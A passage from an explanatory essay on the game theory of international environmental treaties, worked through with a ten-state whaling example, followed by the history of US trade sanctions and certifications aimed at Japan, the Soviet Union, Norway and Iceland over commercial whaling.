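| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 | 20% |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 | 40% |
| 5.5 | 6 | 27 | 45 | 60% |
| 7.5 | 8 | 20 | 25 | 80% |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 100% |

Fewer states stay in the treaty when restraint is cheaper, because a small coalition is then enough to make it worthwhile and any further member can leave without the rest giving up. All ten stay only when restraint costs so much that they gain almost nothing from it. Karp and Simon (2012) point out in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements* that an invention that makes restraint cheaper can therefore leave the world worse off. In the table, the joint payoff falls from 27 to 17 when the cost falls from 5.5 to 1.5.

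### When states can hold back by degrees

A whaling state can usually choose how many whales to spare, and each additional whale costs it more than the last. Barrett (1995), in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, works through this case. If *Q* is the total restraint of all states and *q* is a state's own, the state's payoff is:

*bQ* − *cq*²/2

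An outsider increases its restraint until it would lose as much as it gains from one more unit, which happens when *cq* = *b*. A member of a coalition of *k* states also counts the gain to the other members, so it continues until *cq* = *kb*. If *b* and *c* are both 1, each outsider restrains itself by 1 unit and each member by *k* units.

Suppose one member leaves a coalition of *k*. Its own restraint drops from *k* to 1. The other *k* − 1 members no longer count its gain, so each of them drops from *k* to *k* − 1. Total restraint falls by 2(*k* − 1), and the departing state loses that many units of benefit. Its costs fall from *k*²/2 to 1/2, a saving of (*k*² − 1)/2. It stays only if the saving is no greater than the loss:

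(*k*² − 1)/2 ≤ 2(*k* − 1), or (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) ≤ 0

This holds only for values of *k* from 1 to 3, so at most three states stay. The third gets exactly the same payoff inside as outside, and Barrett assumes that it joins. These are the results for ten states:

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 9.5 | 95 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 112 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 143 |
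| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 185 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 235 |
| 8 | 34 | 65.5 | 403 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 455 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 500 |

A fourth state would get 14 by joining the treaty of three and 15.5 by staying out. If all ten states belonged, a state that left would get 81.5 instead of 50. Large treaties cannot hold because the penalty for leaving grows in proportion to the number of members, while the amount a state saves by leaving grows with the square of that number.

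The three-member treaty raises the joint payoff from 95 to 143, which is about 12% of the possible gain. With a hundred states, three would still stay, and they would secure about 0.1% of the possible gain.

### Large treaties with little to gain

Karp and Simon proved that the limit of three applies much more widely. It holds whenever each unit of restraint is worth the same as the last, states would hold back a little even without a treaty, and the cost of an extra unit rises at a steady or increasing rate.

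Karp and Simon also found an exception. Suppose each state can make small cuts cheaply and much larger cuts at a flat price that only a coalition of eight or more would pay. If one of eight members leaves, the other seven abandon the larger cuts, so the state that left loses more than it saves, and the treaty of eight holds. Karp and Simon think such costs are common where states can choose between several technologies, such as coal, gas and solar power. With the right costs, a treaty of any size can be stable and still achieve a lot.

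Barrett's FAO report also covers cases in which each extra unit of restraint is worth less than the last. In these cases, the stable treaty could include any number of states from none to all, depending on the figures. But when many states shared the resource, a large treaty was stable only if full cooperation would be little better than no treaty, which Barrett called the paradox of cooperation. When one of many members leaves, the others lose little, so it is in their interest to react only slightly.

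Barrett's evidence came partly from simulations, which economists have disputed. In one version, the members choose their emissions before the outsiders do, so they can cut less, knowing that the outsiders will make up part of the difference. This makes membership more attractive, and Barrett found some large stable treaties. But his simulations allowed a state to cut more emissions than it produced. When Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006) kept every state's emissions above zero in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, a stable treaty never had more than four members, and its size was close to the worst possible for them.

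Santiago Rubio and Alistair Ulph showed in the same year that larger treaties can be stable if emissions cannot fall below zero. The size of a stable treaty therefore depends heavily on how a model treats states that have already cut their emissions to zero.

Barrett's paradox has held up better. *The efficacy of international environmental agreements when adaptation matters* (Finus, Furini and Rohrer, 2021) models countries that can protect themselves against climate damage as well as cut emissions. Treaties that include every country can then be stable, but they still achieve little compared with doing nothing. The one exception requires that cutting emissions make protective measures more worthwhile, and the paper found no good evidence that it does. *Barrett's paradox of cooperation* (Finus, Furini and Rohrer, 2024) later replaced the simulations behind Barrett's argument with a full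 mathematical proof.

### Unequal states and payments

If all states are identical, each would rather be an outsider, and the model doesn't explain why three particular states would accept the worse position. Barrett pointed out that it is easier to explain how a treaty could form when states differ, because those with the most to gain would join.

Differences between states can also make a treaty look more effective than it is. Suppose only three of the ten states have whalers. The other seven lose nothing by signing, so a treaty can have seven members without sparing any whales. A whaling state that joined would lose 3.5 and gain back 1, and no other state would hunt more if it later left, so it stays out.

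*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result for pollution. Large stable groups form only if they include countries that gain a lot from emitting and suffer little harm, and those countries contribute little to the cuts. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza also give an example in which inequality breaks up a treaty that would hold among equals.

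Payments can get the three whaling states to hold back. Each one that does so loses 2.5 on balance, while the seven other states together gain 7. Three of those seven are enough to cover the loss, since each pays about 0.83 and gains 1. If one of them stopped paying, the other two would have to pay 2.5 for a combined gain of 2, so they would stop as well. None of the three therefore has a reason to drop out. All the whaling states hold back, and the other four states free ride on the payers.

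When all ten states have whalers, payments alone are not enough. The four states in the stable treaty together gain 4 units from every additional state that holds back. They could pay each of the other six 2.6, slightly more than it loses by holding back, and all ten would hold back. Each of the four would end up with 2.6 instead of 0.5. But if one of the four left, the remaining three would still gain by paying the six, and the state that left would get 6 without paying or holding back. Carraro and Siniscalco also concluded that payments can enlarge a treaty, even to include every state, but only if some states are committed to staying.

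### What a departing state expects the others to do

The stability tests assume that a state expects all the other members to stay when it leaves. This expectation is often short-sighted. In the example with gradual restraint, a state that leaves the treaty of ten gets 81.5 only if the other nine stay together, but a treaty of nine is not stable either.

Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis also studied states that look further ahead, which gives a very different answer in the example. Suppose eight states belong to the treaty and each gets 34. If one leaves, two more find it worthwhile to follow, and the process stops at five members. The first state to leave then gets 29.5, so it does better to stay. The full treaty still fails, because only one more state would follow the first, and the first would get 65.5 instead of 50.

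Another tradition in game theory assumes that the whole treaty collapses if any state leaves. A state that left the ten-member treaty would then get 9.5, so nobody leaves.

| What a departing state expects | Largest stable treaty | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| All the other members stay | 3 | 12% |
| The others stay or leave as suits them | 8 | 76% |
| The treaty collapses | 10 | 100% |

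All three rows have the same payoffs and differ only in the expectation. In the whaling case, governments have little reason to expect a collapse, because the commission kept its commercial catch limits at zero after Iceland left, Norway resumed hunting and Japan left.

Kováč and Schmidt suggest that a state also has reason not to hold out because the others may refuse to sign without it. Suppose the ten states of the first example are about to sign a permanent treaty and one refuses. The other nine could sign now and get 5.5 each a year. Or they could wait a year, getting nothing, and then get 6.5 each a year from a treaty of ten. Waiting is better if they discount the future by less than about 18% a year. The state that refused loses a year of benefits and then faces the same choice again, so it might as well sign at once.

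This works only if the nine do not hold back at all while they wait. If they held back for a year under a temporary deal, the tenth state would get 9 that year instead of 6.5 and would have a strong reason to refuse. Kováč and Schmidt acknowledge that the results of such models depend on whether states can sign short-term agreements. They also assume that a permanent treaty is binding, though they argue that its members would not want to dissolve it. Members of the whaling convention, by contrast, can leave in any year.

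### Asking less of each member

A treaty can also keep more members by requiring less of them. In *Modesty Pays*, Finus (2004) considers whether modest targets explain why some real treaties have more members and more success than the standard model predicts.

Suppose the members count one another's benefits at only a fraction *a* of their full value. Each member then restrains itself by 1 + *a*(*k* − 1) units, and the same calculation as before gives a new limit on membership:

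*k* ≤ 1 + 2/*a*

At full weight, at most three states stay, as before. If *a* is 2/9, all ten stay, and each restrains itself by 3 units, as members did in the treaty of three. Every state gets 25.5, more than either members or outsiders got under the smaller treaty. The joint payoff is 255, which achieves about 40% of the possible gain, up from 12% with three members.

Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, use a similar weight to compare two climate treaties. They give the Kyoto Protocol, which set negotiated targets, a weight close to one, and the 2015 Paris Agreement, which lets countries set their own targets, a much lower weight. In their model, the looser treaty attracts more members and leaves the world better off, even though it doesn't last as long.

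Modest treaties achieve less when many states share the resource. With a hundred states, a treaty modest enough to keep them all secures only about 4% of the possible gain, because it gets 3 units of restraint from each state, while full cooperation would require 100.

In these calculations, a state stays partly because the other members would do a little less if it left. Many real treaties instead set a fixed rule that stays the same however many states belong. If such a rule required each of the ten members to provide 3 units, a state that left would lose 2 units of benefit and save 4 units of cost. The moratorium is a fixed rule, since its limit is zero whether the commission has forty members or eighty-nine.

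Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, try to explain why governments sign such treaties. They point to conventions on migratory species, sea turtles and wetlands that keep gaining members while their texts hardly change. They suggest that a government may sign to commit its successors to a policy it favours. Each government would like future governments to protect nature but is tempted to put off the cost while it is in power, especially if it may soon lose office.

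The number of states that stay in their model depends on two quantities. One is *β*, the weight a government gives to future benefits when it has to pay now, which is 1 if it has no bias towards the present. The other is *s*, the harm that one state's pollution does to each other state, as a share of the harm it does at home. The limit is:

*k* ≤ 2 + √(1 + (1 − *β*²)/*s*²)

With no bias, the limit is again three. When *β* is 0.8, the limit is still three if pollution harms every country equally, but it rises to eight if other states suffer only a tenth as much as the polluter. Harstad and Kessler's explanation therefore works best for treaties that mainly protect something at home, such as a wetland. It would explain less about treaties protecting whales on the high seas, which no country has more reason to protect than any other.

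### Making it costly to leave

A state might also stay because it would have to pay to leave. In the example with gradual restraint, the payment would have to be at least (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3)/2 for a treaty of *k* states, which is 1.5 units for four states and 31.5 for ten. The payment for ten is more than half of what each member of the full treaty gets.

Grabisch and colleagues test this idea in a model where states, which differ in how vulnerable they are to pollution, join or leave one at a time until none wants to switch. They find that a charge for leaving can make the stable treaty larger. They justify the charge by the harm a departing state does to the remaining members, who must split the treaty's running costs among fewer states. But the charge does not apply to states that never joined, and it may make cautious governments less willing to sign.

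*Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares penalties for outsiders with benefits that only members receive, such as shared technology and lower tariffs. Its model divides the world into unequal regions and lets temperature rise with emissions. In the model, both methods sustain coalitions of similar size. Penalties cut emissions more, but members-only benefits leave the regions better off overall.

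In the same model, the stable coalition shrinks as the planet warms. Members respond to higher temperatures by cutting emissions more than outsiders do, so staying outside becomes more attractive. The richer regions stay in, and most of the regions that join and leave are developing ones. If something similar happened with a shared animal stock, a treaty would lose members when the stock most needed protection.

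### Treaties with almost everyone in them

Many real treaties have far more than three or four members. About 150 countries signed the 1992 climate and biodiversity conventions, and 81 belonged to the International Plant Protection Convention when Barrett reviewed it for the FAO. He tested his model against such cases in the FAO's *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered*.

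The plant convention fits the model well because it requires little of its members. They must set up a national organisation that can regulate plant imports and issue a standard health certificate. Most of the fisheries treaties Barrett examined were also weak, and some did little more than organise joint research. He quotes a 1984 judgement that the conservation agreements negotiated before 1970 had probably made little difference to fisheries and wildlife, apart from the one on North Pacific fur seals, which four countries had signed.

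The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is harder to explain because it has many members and requires a great deal of them. Barrett argued that the gap between cooperating and not cooperating was nevertheless small. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that joining would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits. Doing the same alone would still have brought it $1,373 billion, so the United States would have gained far more than it spent whatever other countries did.

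That is a good explanation of why the United States took part, but a weaker one for poorer countries, because the American figures do not apply to them. The protocol also paid developing countries for the cost of complying and restricted trade with countries that had not joined, and the basic model includes neither measure. The protocol's success therefore supports the case for payments and trade measures at least as strongly as it supports the paradox.

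The moratorium doesn't fit neatly either, because it requires nothing of members without whalers and a complete stop from those that have them. The commission's membership of 89 is therefore weak evidence of how much restraint states will accept. The seven states that voted against the ban are a better test. Of these, Japan, Norway and Iceland were still whaling commercially in 2026, while Brazil, Peru, South Korea and Russia were not.

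In the standard model, those four would hold back because the others would hunt more if they did not. This is hard to believe, since the commission kept its limit at zero when Norway resumed whaling. By the 1980s, whaling may have been worth so little to some of the four that, like the United States with the ozone layer, they had reason to stop whatever the others did. American pressure or opinion at home, which the standard model leaves out, may have persuaded others among the four.

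## Can the other states punish a defector?

In the standard model, each state decides once whether to join a treaty. Real governments share a whale stock for decades and can change their policies after seeing what the others did last year. A government tempted to defect therefore has to consider how the others will respond.

### Stopping for good after one defection

Game theorists call this a repeated game. Suppose the ten states agree to hold back, and also agree that if any of them ever defects, all of them will stop holding back for good. Such a plan is a grim trigger. A state that keeps to the agreement gets 6.5 units every year, while a state that defects gets 9 in the first year and nothing afterwards. Let *δ* be the weight that a government gives to next year's payoff, where 1 means that it cares about next year as much as this year. The government does better to keep holding back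 if:

6.5/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 9, or *δ* ≥ 2.5/9 ≈ 0.28

A government gains from defecting only if it cares less than 28% as much about next year as about this year, and few are that impatient. Larger groups look even safer because each state has more to lose if cooperation collapses. With a hundred states, the threshold falls to about 3%. In the example with gradual restraint, the threshold is 50% for any number of states.

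The folk theorems of game theory are general results of this kind. They show that if players are patient enough, threats can sustain any outcome that leaves each of them better off than if nobody cooperated. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, points out that a game repeated forever can't explain why some states don't cooperate, while a game played once can't explain why others do.

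The grim trigger also hurts the states that use it. After one state defects, the other nine are supposed to get nothing forever, although each could have 6.5 a year by forgiving the defector and starting again. Diplomats meet regularly, so one of them would soon propose a fresh start, and all ten governments would accept. A government that expects this can defect, collect its extra 2.5 and then be forgiven.

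### Punishments that the punishers want to carry out

An agreement is renegotiation-proof if the states that have to punish a defector would not rather cancel the punishment and agree on something else. The second model in Barrett's 1994 paper adds this requirement to the repeated game, and its results for treaties with many members are no more encouraging than those of the first.

Barrett's 1998 paper gives a simpler version that fits the ten-state example. He rejects the grim trigger because its punishment never ends. He also rejects tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's last move, because a single defection would leave two players taking turns to defect forever. He instead uses a rule called "Getting Even", under which a state that defects for a year must then hold back alone for a year while all the others hunt. After that, every state holds back again.

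Suppose only four states share the whales, and each gets 0.5 when all of them hold back. One state defects for a year and gets 3. The next year it holds back alone and gets −2.5, for a two-year total of 0.5, compared with 1 if it had kept to the agreement. It will accept this punishment in order to return to the agreement if it gives next year's payoff at least 0.83 times the weight of this year's. The other three have no reason to end the punishment early, because each gets 1 during it and only 0.5 afterward.

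With more states, the punishers start to prefer forgiveness.

| States sharing the whales | Each gets if they forgive at once | Each punisher gets while it punishes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 96.5 | 1 |

If restraint costs a state *c* and gives every state a benefit of *b*, the punishers are willing to punish only if the number of states is no more than 1 + *c*/*b*. Here *c* is 3.5 and *b* is 1, so the limit is 4.5 and at most four states can sustain full cooperation, the same number that stayed in the standard model. As in that model, a larger group can sustain it only if each state gains little from it. If restraint cost each state 149 units instead of 3.5, 150 states could all cooperate, but each would gain only 1 unit overall.

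A lighter punishment looks more promising. In the ten-state example, it would be enough for three of the nine other states to hunt for a year while the defector held back. Those three would get 7 each instead of 6.5, so they would prefer to punish. The six states that kept holding back would get 3.5 each instead of 6.5. Together the six would lose 18 units while the three gained only 1.5, so the six could pay the three to pardon the defector and still be much better off. Barrett shows that if punishers can make such payments, a lighter punishment never raises the limit. If they can't, the three would refuse the pardon, and his limit is probably too strict.

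Barrett also argues that if a treaty can keep states from leaving, it can keep them from cheating at no extra cost, since the worst a cheat can do is behave like an outsider. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements*, reply that this works only if states can see what the others are doing. If they can't, the members have to pay for inspectors. McEvoy and Stranlund find that this expense makes some treaties not worth having, but that the remaining treaties have more members.

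In the ten-state example, suppose inspecting a state costs 1 unit and a state caught cheating pays a fine of 4. Cheating saves a state 2.5, so inspectors must check each member with a probability of 62.5% to deter cheating, which costs each member 0.625 a year. With this added cost, four members would lose by holding back, so the stable treaty now has five, and the ten states together get 29.4 units instead of 26. The weak point is that the model assumes a state caught cheating will pay the fine.

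Inspectors might have caught the Soviet fleets, which kept a second logbook to hide their real catches. But inspectors would not stop Norway, Iceland and Japan, which have hunted openly and reported their catches.

### States with no whalers to send

Getting Even, or punishing a defector by defecting in turn, works only if the punishers can do what the defector did. Most of the moratorium's supporters have no whaling fleet and don't want one. If Australia threatened to resume whaling unless Norway stopped, nobody would believe it, because Australia would have to build ships to kill animals that its own voters want alive. Norway would also have little to fear, since its whalers hunt a different stock in a different ocean.

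Mitchell (1995) reports that Japan and Norway were threatening to leave the commission unless it lifted the moratorium, and to set their own quotas with no international observers on their ships. Mazzanti (1999), in *Management of Whales as Mixed Good and Shared Resource*, builds a bargaining model in which the whaling states can threaten to hunt more, while the other side can only threaten the whaling states' trade.

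Trade threats also have a free-rider problem. Suppose one of the nine other states in the example could make a defector hold back again, but only by imposing a sanction that would lose the sender 2 units a year. The nine would gain 9 units in total, but the sender would get only 1 of them, so each state would rather another imposed the sanction.

In the whaling dispute, the United States was usually the state that pressed others to comply. According to *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling*, American efforts to secure compliance were central to both the stricter rules of 1974 and the moratorium.

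### Two American laws

American law gives the government two ways to punish a whaling state. Both begin with certification, in which the Secretary of Commerce formally notifies the president that a foreign country's fishing or whaling "diminishes the effectiveness" of an international conservation programme.

Under the Pelly Amendment of 1971, the president may ban imports of fish products from a certified country, as far as world trade rules allow. The president may also do nothing, but must tell Congress within sixty days what action he has taken and explain anything short of a full ban. The Packwood-Magnuson Amendment of 1979 is stricter. The United States controls fishing within 200 miles of its coast and used to allocate part of the catch to foreign fleets. After certification, the Secretary of State must cut the offending country's allocation by at least half, as Verity (1988) explained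 in *Letter From Secretary of Commerce Verity to President Reagan*.

Both laws apply even if a country has not broken a treaty, so the United States can punish it for a catch that the whaling convention allows, such as one made under an objection.

The US government first tried this over whaling in 1974. Japan and the Soviet Union had objected to the commission's limit of 5,000 minke whales and then exceeded it. The Commerce Department certified both countries, but in January 1975 President Ford announced that he would not ban imports of their fish, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (2011).

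Threats could also push a state from one way of avoiding a ban to another. In 1976 the commission banned the hunting of Bryde's whales in the South Pacific, and the United States threatened Japan with sanctions if it objected. Japan didn't object, but it issued permits to kill the whales for research, as it later did in the Antarctic.

### Japan trades its objection for fish

In the autumn of 1984, Japanese whalers were about to hunt sperm whales, for which the International Whaling Commission had set a zero limit. Japan had objected to that limit and to the moratorium. Japanese boats were catching about $500 million worth of fish a year in American waters. Certification by the United States would have reduced that catch, costing Japan far more than any whale hunt was worth.

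American officials reportedly told Japan that they would begin to certify it as soon as its whalers killed a sperm whale. Scully's *Memorandum From the Director of Oceans and Polar Affairs* describes a compromise that Japan was considering, which the diplomats called a "life estate". Japan would build no new whaling ships, and the hunt would dwindle as the old ships wore out and the whalers retired. Japan also warned that it could make no concessions if the United States certified it during the talks, and the State Department took the warning seriously.

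On 13 November 1984 the United States and Japan made a two-stage deal, summarized in the State Department's *Night Note to President Reagan* (1984). Japan withdrew its objection to the sperm whale ban that December. If it also agreed by 1 April 1985 to withdraw its objection to the moratorium, with effect from 1988, it could continue limited whaling until then without American sanctions. Its whalers could kill 400 sperm whales in each of the 1984 and 1985 seasons, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Japan OKs agreement to end sperm whale hunting in '88*. Senator Bob Packwood, who had sponsored the stricter law, called the deal the best the United States could get.

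American conservation groups sued, arguing that the Secretary of Commerce had no right to make such a bargain because the law obliged him to certify any country that exceeded the commission's limits. The lower courts sided with them, and Japan made its withdrawal depend on the outcome of the appeal. On 30 June 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that neither amendment required the Secretary to certify Japan, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Japan Whaling Ass'n v. American Cetacean Soc'y* (1986).

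The ruling preserved the deal and left the government free to bargain in future. If the Secretary had been obliged to certify Japan, he would have had nothing to offer it for withdrawing its objection. But a threat is also less credible when officials can waive it.

Japan's whalers then moved to research permits, and the commission passed a resolution asking Japan not to issue them until doubts about the science were resolved. In February 1988, Commerce Secretary William Verity certified Japan. In April, Reagan announced in his *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives* (1988) that he was withholding all of Japan's fishing privileges and barring it from future allocations until the problem was corrected. He called this the strongest sanction possible under the Packwood-Magnuson Amendment, but he didn't ban Japanese fish imports.

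By then Japan was asking for only 3,000 tonnes of sea snails and 5,000 tonnes of Pacific whiting, because American boats were taking over the fishing grounds. Its research whaling continued. Japan had given up a legal right it could never recover in exchange for access to fish it would probably soon have lost anyway.

The deal still cut Japan's Antarctic catch by more than four-fifths, because its whalers then needed research permits. It also left Japan bound by the moratorium when Australia took it to court in 2010.

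### The Soviet Union keeps its catch

The United States had less success with the Soviet Union. For 1984–85 the commission set a limit of 4,224 minke whales in the Southern Hemisphere, and American officials calculated that the Soviet and Japanese fleets could each take 1,941. Japan, which had just made its deal, kept to that number, but the Soviet fleet exceeded it.

Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige certified the Soviet Union on 1 April 1985, and the government halved the Soviet fishing allocation. In *Message to the Congress Reporting on the Whaling Activities*, Reagan (1985) said he would not also ban imports of Soviet fish because the Soviet Union could easily sell its king crab elsewhere. He added that a ban could cause American fishermen, who caught fish for a joint venture with the Soviet Union, to lose 90,000 tonnes of catch and more than $12 million.

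Soviet whalers killed exactly as many minke whales in each of the two Antarctic seasons after the sanction as they had in 1983–84, even though the United States cut the Soviet fishing allocation in 1986 as well. The Soviet Union then stopped commercial whaling, but the unchanged catch makes it hard to attribute this to the lost fishing allocation.

### Norway and Iceland give way

Norwegian boats didn't fish in American waters, so the Packwood-Magnuson Amendment could not hurt them. The United States could only threaten to ban Norwegian fish imports. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Norway to the Department of State*, Norway's whaling commissioner, Per Tresselt, told an American diplomat in July 1985 that he doubted such a ban would be legal under GATT, the world trade agreement of the time. He added that his prime minister was not inclined to yield to outside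 pressure. He had also noticed that the United States had not restricted Soviet fish exports, and said it would cause concern if a close ally fared worse.

Baldrige certified Norway on 9 June 1986, and on 3 July the Norwegian government announced that it would suspend commercial whaling after the 1987 season. Reagan (1986), in *Message to the Congress on Norwegian Noncompliance With the International Whaling Commission*, then spared Norway any sanctions, on the understanding that it would not resume whaling without the commission's approval. But Norway did not withdraw its objection, so it kept the legal right to resume.

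Iceland was more exposed, because its economy depended on fish exports and the United States was its main customer. It had not objected to the moratorium, and its whalers were hunting under research permits. The American government did not dispute the research, but it opposed Iceland's plan to sell 95% of the meat to Japan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Whaling Dispute Sours U.S.-Iceland Relations, Erodes Support for NATO Base*. In July 1986 Iceland suspended its hunt to avoid a boycott of its fish. Prime Minister Steingrímur Hermannsson called the American threat "an intolerable and flagrant intervention" in Iceland's affairs (Los Angeles Times, *Iceland Angrily Halts Whaling, Blames U.S.*, 1986).

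The two governments then spent two years bargaining over how many whales Iceland could kill for research. About $200 million of Icelandic fish was at stake in July 1987, when the United States put off certification. In September it agreed not to certify Iceland for killing 80 fin and 20 sei whales that year. In June 1988 it accepted a catch of up to 68 fin and 10 sei whales, along with promises to improve the research, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Iceland* (1988). Iceland later reported catching 80 fin whales in 1987 and 68 in each of the next two years. The threat kept Iceland's hunt small, but the United States had to approve the killing of fin whales.

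### Certifying without punishing

The promises Norway and Iceland had made lasted only a few years. In June 1992 the Norwegian prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, announced that commercial whaling would resume the next year, and Iceland announced that it was leaving the commission. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Brundtland acted under pressure from the fishing industry and that she said she was prepared for harsh criticism abroad.

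The United States went on certifying whaling states for another two decades.

| Year | State certified | Reason | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Japan, Soviet Union | Exceeding a minke limit | No sanction |
| 1985 | Soviet Union | Exceeding a minke limit | Half of its fishing allocation |
| 1986 | Norway | Commercial hunt | No sanction after a promise to stop |
| 1988 | Japan | Research hunt | All of its fishing allocation |
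| 1990, 1992 | Norway | Research hunt | No import ban |
| 1993 | Norway | Commercial hunt | No import ban |
| 1995, 2000 | Japan | Research hunts | No import ban |
| 1996 | Canada | Two bowhead whales | No import ban |
| 2004 | Iceland | Research hunt | No import ban |
| 2011 | Iceland | Commercial hunt | Diplomatic measures |
| 2014 | Iceland | Trade in whale meat | No import ban |

The clearest test was the certification of Norway in 1993. Norway had broken the understanding on which Reagan had spared it from sanctions. In *Message to the Congress on Whaling Activities of Norway*, Clinton (1993) said the United States was "deeply opposed to commercial whaling". Even so, the United States continued to import Norwegian fish, and Norway continued to hunt whales.

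The law also covers states outside the treaty. Canada left the commission in 1982, but the US government still certified it after hunters killed two bowhead whales under Canadian licences (Clinton, 1997, *Message to the Congress on Canadian Whaling Activities*).

In December 2010, nineteen American campaign groups asked the government to certify Iceland and impose trade sanctions on fishing businesses linked to its whaling industry. Iceland had exported more than 1,200 tonnes of whale products worth over $17 million to Japan in the previous two years, according to the Animal Welfare Institute. The government certified Iceland but did not restrict its trade. In *Message to the Congress Reporting on Pelly Certification and Icelandic Whaling*, Obama (2011) ordered diplomatic measures instead and told government departments to report on them within six months. Iceland replied, in a statement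 reproduced in Scoop's *Icelandic Whaling Activities*, that its whale stocks were abundant and that the certification had no legal or scientific basis. Four years later, its whalers made their largest catch of fin whales since the ban.

No US president has ever used the Pelly Amendment to ban fish imports from a country over whaling. That alone doesn't prove the law failed, because, as Barrett points out, a threat that works never has to be carried out. Japan gave ground in 1984, and Norway and Iceland did in 1986, all before the United States had punished them. But after 1988 no whaling state gave up a hunt in response to certification under the amendment.

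### Why some threats worked

Potential losses explain part of the pattern. Japan risked half of a $500 million catch in 1984, but only some snails and whiting in 1988. Iceland depended on American buyers, while the Soviet Union could sell its crab elsewhere. But potential losses don't explain why Norway yielded in 1986 and held firm in 1993, since it risked the same fish exports under the law both times.

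By 1993 Norway had better reason to think that the United States was bluffing. In 1985 Tresselt could point to only one recent case in which the president had chosen not to ban fish imports from a whaling state, but by 1993 there were several. Presidents held back partly because sanctions would also have harmed American interests. Reagan wanted to protect American fishermen who worked with the Soviet Union. Iceland hosted a base with 3,000 American servicemen, and its fisheries minister said in 1986 that the country would have to reconsider its relationship with the United States.

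Other members could also retaliate against the United States within the commission, because it needed their votes for the bowhead hunt in Alaska. Tresselt said in 1985 that some Norwegians wanted to use the bowhead vote against the Americans, although he hoped for instructions that would let him be flexible.

Cutting a foreign fishing allocation was a more credible threat than banning imports because American boats could catch the fish instead. The United States therefore wanted to carry out the punishment, as Barrett's model requires. But such a threat works only if the target believes that good behaviour will spare it, and the Americans wanted the fish whether or not Japan hunted whales. Once they had taken the fish, they had no allocation left to withhold.

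An import ban had the opposite weakness. It would have deprived American buyers of the fish and exposed American exporters to the risk of retaliation, and it would have helped the whales only if the whaling state gave in. The ozone treaty's trade restrictions, by contrast, also stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty, so members have their own reason to impose them.

Trade law was a further obstacle. GATT generally forbade its members to restrict imports, with exceptions for protecting animals and conserving natural resources. Mazzanti argues that those exceptions would cover a threat over whales only in narrow cases, for instance if a treaty provided for trade sanctions, which the whaling convention does not. The American embassy in Oslo asked Washington in 1985 whether Tresselt was right about GATT, and the State Department's historians have found no reply.

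Whaling may also have mattered less in the 1980s than these threats suggest. Mitchell says that Japan, Peru and Russia all accepted the moratorium under American pressure, but Russia never withdrew the Soviet objection, and the Soviet fleet had been hunting depleted whale stocks with ageing ships. A threat is most likely to succeed when the target is already close to giving up, so sanctions may work less well against a government determined to continue than the American successes suggest.

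### The cost of giving in

Whaling states often said that pressure made them more determined. The American embassy in Reykjavik reported, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Iceland*, that nothing since independence had inflamed Icelandic nationalism as much as the whaling dispute, apart from the "cod wars" with Britain over fishing limits. Icelanders had at least recognised that the British had an economic interest in the cod. In Japan, too, the dispute became one of national culture. At the commission's 1989 meeting, the Japanese commissioner complained that a "meat-eating culture" was using the commission to dominate a "fish-eating culture".

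In the ten-state example, the only effect of a sanction is to make defecting less attractive. A real government may also lose support at home if it gives in to foreigners, and a public threat makes that loss greater. Japan made a similar point in 1984 when it warned that certification would end the talks, and the quiet deal that followed achieved more than the public sanction of 1988.

The evidence for a backlash is weaker than the whaling states claimed, though. A government that wants to avoid sanctions has a reason to say that they will backfire. Norway gave way less than four weeks after its certification. When it resumed whaling in 1993, its industry was asking for the hunt and it had never surrendered its legal right to whale, so it is hard to tell how much difference resentment made.

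These threats led to pauses in whaling that saved thousands of whales, even if the threats left the whaling states no more willing to accept the rule. Norway had no commercial hunt for five seasons, and Iceland killed no whales from 1990 until 2003.

Iceland's government was responding to a debate at home when it announced its whaling bill in September 2026. AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026) quotes a campaigner who saw considerable political and public support for a ban. Her reasons were ethical, veterinary, legal and conservation ones, and did not include a threat to Iceland's fish exports.

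## Are the objecting states free riders, or do they want a different treaty?

A free rider wants other states to keep observing the ban while it hunts. The whaling states say they instead want a treaty under which any member could hunt abundant whales within safe limits. The difference affects what might bring them back. A free rider needs a penalty or a reward before it will do its part, while a state that thinks the rule is wrong might accept a different rule, or payment for accepting this one.

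### The whaling states' case

The objecting states' argument starts with the 1946 convention, which treats conserving whales as a means to an orderly whaling industry. Under Article V, members must base their rules on scientific findings and consider the interests of the industry and its customers. At the commission's 2018 meeting, Japan's vice-minister for fisheries, Masaaki Taniai, asked members to return to the commission's original role, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018). Norway was blunter in March 2025, when it told the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission, a smaller body it belongs to, that since 1982 the whaling commission had been "an example of how an international organization shall not work" (NAMMCO, 2025).

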